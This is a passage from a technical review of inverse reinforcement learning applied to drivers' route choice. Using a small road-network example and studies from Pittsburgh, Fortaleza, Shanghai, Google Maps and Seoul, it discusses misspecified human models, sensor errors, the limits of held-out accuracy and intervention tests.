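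The same method can represent an electric car's battery or a time limit on a rented bicycle. Consumption can be negative, as when a car recharges, but the proof of a unique solution does not cover that case. The analyst has to know the limit and whom it applies to. If the analyst knows which drivers have the deadline, the example's data again give the correct weights. If not, the three route shares can't determine both weights and the proportion of drivers with the deadline.

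Ignorance of a route is harder to model than a deadline, because it needn't depend on the route's cost. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

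Simulations on small grids tested mistakes about a person's options by varying which options the person had and which ones the robot thought the person had. The mistake usually did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. When the person would have made the same choice from either set, assuming too many options and assuming too few had opposite effects, one harmful and one helpful, which cancelled out on average. The worst results occurred when the robot's set contained the best option, which the person's set lacked, and the person's set contained options that the robot's lacked. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

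This suggests that an observer of traffic should check whether drivers know about the best route, for example in a navigation app's log, before interpreting their failure to take it.

### Missed and mistaken detections

If the camera at C misses one car in five, 7.6% of all trips appear as ABD in the data although the driver took ABCD. Cars on ACD that the camera misses are recorded as A, D, which is an impossible route because no road connects A and D directly. If the observer discards these records, ABD appears more popular than ACD, and the observer concludes that drivers enjoy both minutes and lights. Even if the camera missed only one car in ten, the estimated weight of a minute would be slightly positive.

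With a model of the sensors, we can calculate the probability of a record. For each trip that could have produced it, we multiply the trip's probability by the probability that the sensors would turn the trip into that record, then add the results. In the example, a record of A, B, D has a 79% chance of coming from ABD and a 21% chance of coming from ABCD. Replacing each of these records with its most likely trip would not help, because that trip is always ABD.

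*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) combines this idea with maximum-entropy estimation. The learner is a robot that hears a patrolling robot but mostly can't see it, and it knows how loudness depends on distance. The algorithm uses the current weights to calculate how probable each hidden trajectory is given the sounds, then uses those probabilities to average the feature totals. It finds new weights that reproduce those averages and repeats both steps. When there are too many trajectories to list, it samples them.

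This method requires the observer to know how often the sensors fail. In the example, the observer can work this out from the impossible records. Cars on ACD appear as A, D in 6.8% of all trips and as A, C, D in 27.4%, so the camera misses one fifth of them. An observer who discards the impossible records loses the evidence needed to correct the others.

*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) estimates the sensor's reliability from the confidence scores of a computer vision system. In the experiment, a robot watched a person sort onions and then sorted some itself. It put nine onions in the bin for blemished ones, and eight belonged there. A version that estimated the sensor model by treating its observations as correct put eleven in the bin, and again eight belonged there. These numbers are small, and the method assumes that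 errors in different features of an observation are independent. On a road network, heavy rain could violate that assumption by making many cameras fail together.

### How far a wrong model can distort the reward

No model of drivers will be completely accurate, so an observer needs to know whether a small inaccuracy can cause a large error in the estimated reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that an observer who assumed the softmax rule made much worse inferences than one who knew the bias. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the softmax rule.

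The theoretical results of Skalse and Abate are less encouraging. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the reward can be any function of the moves, then for the softmax models an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a large error in the reward. This can happen when preferences are very weak. For example, weights of −0.002 per minute and −0.005 per light produce route shares within 0.2 percentage points of those for weights of +0.002 and +0.005, but the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

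They also prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor, or about where moves lead, can cause an error of at least 0.5, which they call very large. For the discount factor, this happens because of potential shaping, where a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour at one discount factor does affect it at another. If the potential at some junction is 100, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the reward by 1, equivalent to five minutes of driving. A mistake about α does no harm on this measure because it only rescales the reward.

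These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of them. A short list of features excludes most large potentials, but the example has only two features, and its estimates still had the wrong sign in several cases.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too construct a case in which a tiny bias causes a large error, but the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

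average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the true weights. The constant c is a lower bound on the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. The error bound also requires that the data identify the weights. It implies that a better model of behaviour reduces the largest possible error in the reward.

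How reassuring this is depends on c. In the example, one combination of the weights barely affects the route shares, so c is at most 0.04 and the multiplier 2/c is at least 50. The faulty camera produces a divergence of only 0.024 from the true route shares, but the bound then allows a squared error of about 1.2, and the actual squared error is 1.07. The error is proportionate to the divergence, as Hong and colleagues say, but the multiplier can be large enough to reverse the signs of both weights. Features that vary more independently across routes would increase c and make the estimates more robust.

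Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on grids and in a spacecraft-landing game, simulating players who misjudged the physics, were short-sighted or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The experiments suggest that better models of behaviour lead to better estimates, but each had only one unknown reward parameter, so an error in one weight couldn't offset an error in another, as it can with minutes and lights.

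*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm by how well the inferred reward works when an agent acts on it. The paper assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the expert follows the softmax rule. The learner can choose the environment for each demonstration, as a researcher with a driving simulator could. It first tries every environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. With n rounds of demonstrations, the loss from using the inferred reward in the worst of these environments falls roughly as 1/n. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods.

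Villin and colleagues show that if the expert does not follow the assumed rule, the loss includes an extra term proportional to the expert's shortfall under that rule. The shortfall can be small even when the estimated weights are badly wrong. In the camera example, counting the hidden parts, the recorded route shares fall short of the softmax optimum by 0.024, or seven seconds of driving. An agent that reproduced those shares on the same roads would lose almost nothing. But if roadworks then delayed traffic between B and C, the estimated weights would predict more trips along ABCD, when real drivers would make fewer.

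## How well estimated rewards predict real drivers

Researchers usually test a model of drivers by estimating its weights from some of the recorded trips and predicting the rest. The score depends on what they predict. In the example, suppose an observer has found the true weights and always predicts the most probable option. The predicted route, ABCD, is right for only 37.8% of trips. Predictions of the next place are right 73.8% of the time, or 62.5% if we leave out C, where there is only one road. So a low score doesn't mean the weights are wrong, and scores can't be compared between studies that use different measures.

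Real drivers disagree about which route to take. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) asked 21 students who drove regularly to choose among seven routes between two familiar places. At most eight students preferred the same route in any of the six situations described, such as rush hour or fresh snow, so predicting one route for everyone would have been right for at most 38% of them.

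### Rewards compared with recorded habits

The first large tests date from 2008 and used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles in three months, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. In their maximum-entropy paper, Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 features, which counted the miles on each kind of road and the turns of each type. They estimated the weights from a fifth of the trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their origins and destinations.

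| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips that match on at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Error-based rule | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The last two rows compare the error-based and log-sum likelihoods on real drivers. The log-sum version did better by about one point of distance and made a typical recorded route 2.9 times as probable. Part of that advantage may come from considering only reasonably good routes, which reduced the probability the model could assign to poor ones.

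*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used 80% of the trips for estimation and added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate weight for every road segment. The shared distance rose to 82.6%, and 61.0% of trips matched on at least 90% of their distance. The fastest-route rule scored almost the same as before, so the test trips were probably about as hard as the earlier ones. The route results don't show whether the improvement came from the extra data or the extra features.

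They also predicted 55,725 turns at junctions with more than one option, again given the destination. Random guessing was right 46.4% of the time. A Markov model, which predicts the turn drivers most often took in the same situation, was right 86.2% of the time. The reward model was right 91.0% of the time, or 93.2% when it also used the time of day and traffic reports.

The Markov model did worse when it took the destination into account. It was right 85.8% of the time when the whole map was one destination area, but only 59.3% of the time when the map was divided into four million small areas. Few earlier trips had passed the same junction on the way to the same small area, so the model often had almost no data to predict from. A reward model avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for every destination and works out a new route for each.

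When the destination was unknown, the reward model's advantage depended on how much of the trip had been observed. After a tenth of the trip, its predicted destination was 6.7 km from the true one on average, compared with 9.3 km for the best Markov model and 7.7 km for an existing system that assumes drivers make efficient progress. After 60% of the trip, the existing system was slightly more accurate than the reward model, with an average error of 4.5 km compared with 4.7 km.

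In Fortaleza, the Markov model predicted drivers' movements better than the estimated rewards did. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues used number plates that the city's sensors recorded between 4 and 8 p.m. on one Friday in September 2017. They started a new trip whenever a car went undetected for more than 30 minutes and dropped trips with fewer than six detections, which left 48,920 trips. They estimated the weights of distance and travel time from 80% of these trips, then predicted each next sensor in the other 9,784 without using the driver's destination.

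To do this, their model weights every possible destination, with more weight on those that make the path so far probable. One version starts from how often trips from the same origin ended at each destination, and the other starts with all destinations equally likely.

| Method | Next sensor correct | Correct or within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with destination frequencies | 69.57% | 77.83% |
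| Reward model without them | 64.52% | 72.53% |
| Nearest sensor by travel time | 58.70% | 65.21% |
| Nearest sensor by distance | 20.74% | 39.28% |
| Markov model | 74.10% | 81.51% |

The paper's discussion swaps the first two accuracies. The results table lists them correctly, and the discussion's ratios to the Markov model's score (87% without the frequencies and 94% with them) agree with the table.

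The Markov model is a strong baseline, though Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues call it an upper bound. It uses only the current sensor, so a model that also uses the path leading there could beat it. Their own paper cites a neural network that did slightly better than a Markov model on this task.

They also stress that their model has a few parameters, whereas the Markov model has 73,712 transition probabilities. That comparison is fair for the version that scored 64.52%, but the better version also needs a table of destination frequencies for each origin, which could have about as many entries as the Markov model.

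We can learn little about the two weights from the accuracy. The nearest-sensor rule makes the same prediction for every car at a given sensor, even if the car has just come from the predicted place. The reward model can use the path so far to estimate the direction of travel, which might account for much of its lead. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues report no scores for other weights, including weights with the sign that their prior ruled out, so we can't tell how much the accuracy depends on the weights they estimated. All the trips took place on one evening, so the test doesn't show whether the model would work at other times, such as a Sunday morning.

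### What more flexible rewards add

In a weighted sum, each extra minute or traffic light counts the same on every trip. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling with context-dependent rewards*, replaced the sum with a neural network whose reward for a road link can depend on the destination. They trained it by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on 24,470 taxi trips with passengers, made over six days in 2015 in a part of Shanghai with 712 links. They kept only trips of at least 15 links because drivers took the shortest path on about 80% of shorter trips, and all the models did about equally well on those.

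The neural reward model was compared with recursive logit, with path-size logit over the five shortest routes, and with neural networks that imitate drivers without estimating a reward. The measures included the number of edits needed to turn the predicted route into a real one and the similarity between predicted and actual route frequencies. The neural reward model did best on every measure. It also did best on trips to destinations absent from the training data, even when trained on only 100 trips.

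Flexibility alone does not explain this result. Zhao and Liang also tested a path-size logit with a neural network inside, and it performed about as well as the linear version given the same features and candidate routes. Their best model also had features that the recursive logit's reward lacked, such as the remaining distance to the destination and the number of turns on the shortest path there. Without these features, it did much worse.

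The remaining distance had by far the largest influence on the learned reward, and Zhao and Liang interpret this influence as a preference for shorter routes. But in a model of planning, this distance belongs in the value function v, not in the reward for the current link. A reward that includes it can predict well, but we can't read it as a list of preferences because it combines what drivers like with how they reach their destination.

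Google's data allow a clearer comparison of linear and flexible rewards. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, using a road network with 200 million states. They counted a prediction as correct only if the route with the highest reward matched the driver's route exactly. For cars worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8% with Google's travel times and hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. They also report a 24% gain, but only for two-wheelers such as mopeds in their test cities.

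The table shows what each kind of reward achieved in those cities.

| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate weight for each link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network and link weights | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

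For cars, the linear reward accounted for 2.8 of the 7.6 points gained. Replacing it with a neural network added less than one point. Most of the rest came from giving every link its own weight, which helps only on roads in the data.

The last four rows are for a new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning. It finds the best total reward from every place to the destination with an ordinary shortest-path search, then applies the log-sum recursion a fixed number of times, H. The resulting policy follows the softmax rule for the next H moves and takes the best route after that. Training adjusts the reward to reduce the difference between the links this policy uses and those that drivers used.

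With H = 1, the algorithm uses the error-based rule, and with no limit on H it becomes maximum-entropy estimation. In the example, 52.5% of drivers go from A to B when H = 1. The share is 65.8% when H = 2, which already matches the full log-sum answer because no trip involves more than two real choices. On Google's network, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan the near part of a trip in detail and approximate the rest. But with linear rewards, the new algorithm was only 0.3 points more accurate than maximum entropy, which is weak evidence about how people plan.

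The choice of likelihood made almost no difference to accuracy. With the most flexible reward, the error-based rule scored 49.9% for cars and maximum entropy scored 50.1%. In the example, fitting the wrong one of these likelihoods made both weights positive but didn't change the best route, so a test based on the best route could not have detected the change in the weights.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale α. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best route unchanged but makes all the other routes much less probable. The rewards with a separate weight for each link matched more car routes exactly than the linear rewards did, but their average log loss was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear rewards. Rewards that are too large relative to the random part would produce this pattern. Such a model may be adequate for recommending a single route, but planners can't use it to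 predict how traffic will divide between routes.

Some of the link weights compensate for errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for it. This improves the predictions, but if someone corrected the map and kept the adjustment, the model would make the road too attractive.

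The trips also come from people who were using Google's navigation. Many of them probably followed the suggested route, so the data partly record earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues removed noisy and poor routes, but they acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that do not reflect users' "true latent preferences".

### Predicting one person's route

So far, the models have mostly used one reward for everyone in a region. Zhao and Liang also added a set of learned numbers for each of the 50 taxi drivers with the most trips. This made a typical held-out route 1.4 times as probable, which suggests that drivers differ in lasting ways.

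*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) estimates a separate cost for every link on every trip. The data are 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul, on a network of 14,769 links. A neural network takes the driver's past speeds and accelerations, the departure time, the surroundings of the origin and destination, and current traffic. It returns a probability distribution for the perceived cost of each link. The model then draws link costs from these distributions and assumes the driver takes the route with the lowest total cost. This resembles a random-utility model in which the driver knows the hidden part of every link's cost before setting out.

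The main measure is the number of links that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number of links in either route. The new model scored 0.666 on held-out trips. The best of the five baselines, a path-size logit with a neural network, scored 0.533, and recursive logit scored 0.422.

These numbers are hard to compare because the models were scored differently. For the two path-size models, Kim and colleagues averaged the overlap over ten candidate routes, weighted by their probabilities. For recursive logit and the adversarial model, they drew 30 routes and kept the one closest to the driver's. Their own model predicted a single route. In the example, a model with the true weights would score 0.46 under the first procedure, nearly 1 under the second and 0.53 if it predicted only its most probable route. Their model's lead over the path-size models may therefore come partly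 from the scoring. The scoring does not explain its lead over recursive logit, which was scored generously, although a poor choice of features could also explain recursive logit's low score.

The estimated costs are less certain than the routes because many sets of link costs make the same route cheapest. Training therefore penalizes costs that differ from average travel times. Without this penalty, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.505. Far from the driver's route, the estimated costs stay close to the average times. Kim and colleagues conclude that drivers form personal views only about roads near their route. But the penalty would produce the same pattern whatever drivers thought of the distant roads, because those roads barely affect which route is cheapest.

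The personal costs also combine beliefs with tastes. In one case, the fastest route took 11.5 minutes, but the driver chose one that took 13.6. The model explains this by giving the fastest route a perceived time of 25.9 minutes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the driver overestimated the delay at a motorway entrance, but the driver may have known the delay and disliked merging.

### Why held-out accuracy does not show that a reward is correct

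Testing on held-out trips can show that a model has merely memorised its training data, but it can't reveal errors that affect both sets of data. Suppose again that the camera at C misses one car in five and the observer discards the impossible records. Of the remaining records, 38.2% show ABD and 32.5% show ABCD. The observer then estimates positive weights that make ABD the best route, so they score 38.2% on held-out records. The true weights predict ABCD and score only 32.5%. A larger test set from the same cameras would strengthen the evidence for the wrong weights.

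Even with perfect records, a wrong reward can score as well as the true one, as the positive weights from the wrong likelihood do. The average log-probability of the held-out trips is a stricter measure because it accounts for every route's share, but it also gives both models the same score because they fit the shares exactly.

Tran and colleagues account for this when they grade evidence in their August 2026 review. They treat held-out trips as evidence about prediction for the same population and network, and tests in new settings as evidence about transfer. To assess whether a method has recovered preferences, they require interventions or data with known true parameters. Simulations can supply known parameters, but the simulated drivers follow whatever rule the researcher programmed, so testing whether a method has recovered real drivers' preferences requires interventions.

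By these standards, they still find only limited evidence for actual interventions and for transfer between networks. They describe their review as selective, so it may have missed relevant studies. They credit Zhao and Liang with predicting trips to new destinations, but note that this does not show that the reward would stay the same in another city or under another policy. They call the Google study emerging evidence, partly because the evaluation is proprietary.

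Barnes and colleagues tested transfer between five regions by training a model in each and evaluating it in the other four. Accuracy was lower than the local model's in 18 of the 20 cases, by as much as 9.1% for a model trained in Barcelona and evaluated in Syracuse. They attribute the drop to local preferences. Differences in road layout or map errors could also cause it, even if drivers in both places had the same preferences.

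### Predicting behaviour after a toll or a closure

In an intervention test, the observer estimates the weights before a change to the road network and keeps them fixed afterwards. The observer then updates the recorded features, for example by removing a closed link or adding minutes for roadworks, and forecasts the new route shares. Once drivers have had time to learn about the change, the observer compares the forecast with the routes they take.

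Zhao and Liang did the first half of such a test by removing a link and computing new routes. Kim and colleagues did the same by raising the travel time on one road. Their model predicted that one driver would stop using the road when its travel time reached 1.5 minutes, another at 6 minutes and a third at 9. These forecasts are specific enough to check, but neither study compared its forecasts with the routes of drivers who faced such a change.

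The competing rewards must give different forecasts for the change. In the example with hills, closing the link from B to D would not show whether drivers mind minutes or hills, but roadworks between B and C would. The two forecasts for ABCD's share were 28.9% and 37.8%. With 500 recorded trips, the standard error of the share is about 2 points, so the test could distinguish between the two forecasts.

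Congestion can make the right reward fail such a test. Suppose the link from B to D closes and the diverted cars slow the road from A to C by a minute. Drivers with the true weights will then take ABCD on 57.4% of trips, but the old travel times imply 52.5%, so an observer who used them might reject the true weights. The forecast therefore needs either travel times measured after the closure or a model of how traffic changes them. Using measured times tests the reward alone, while using a model tests the model too. A planner who has to decide before the closure can only use a model.

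If drivers have never paid a toll on these roads, their old trips contain no information about the weight of a euro. The observer can estimate that weight from the response to the first toll and then forecast the response to a later increase. However, other things may change between the two dates, such as fuel prices or the routes that navigation apps suggest. Comparing the tolled road with similar toll-free roads would help separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the toll.
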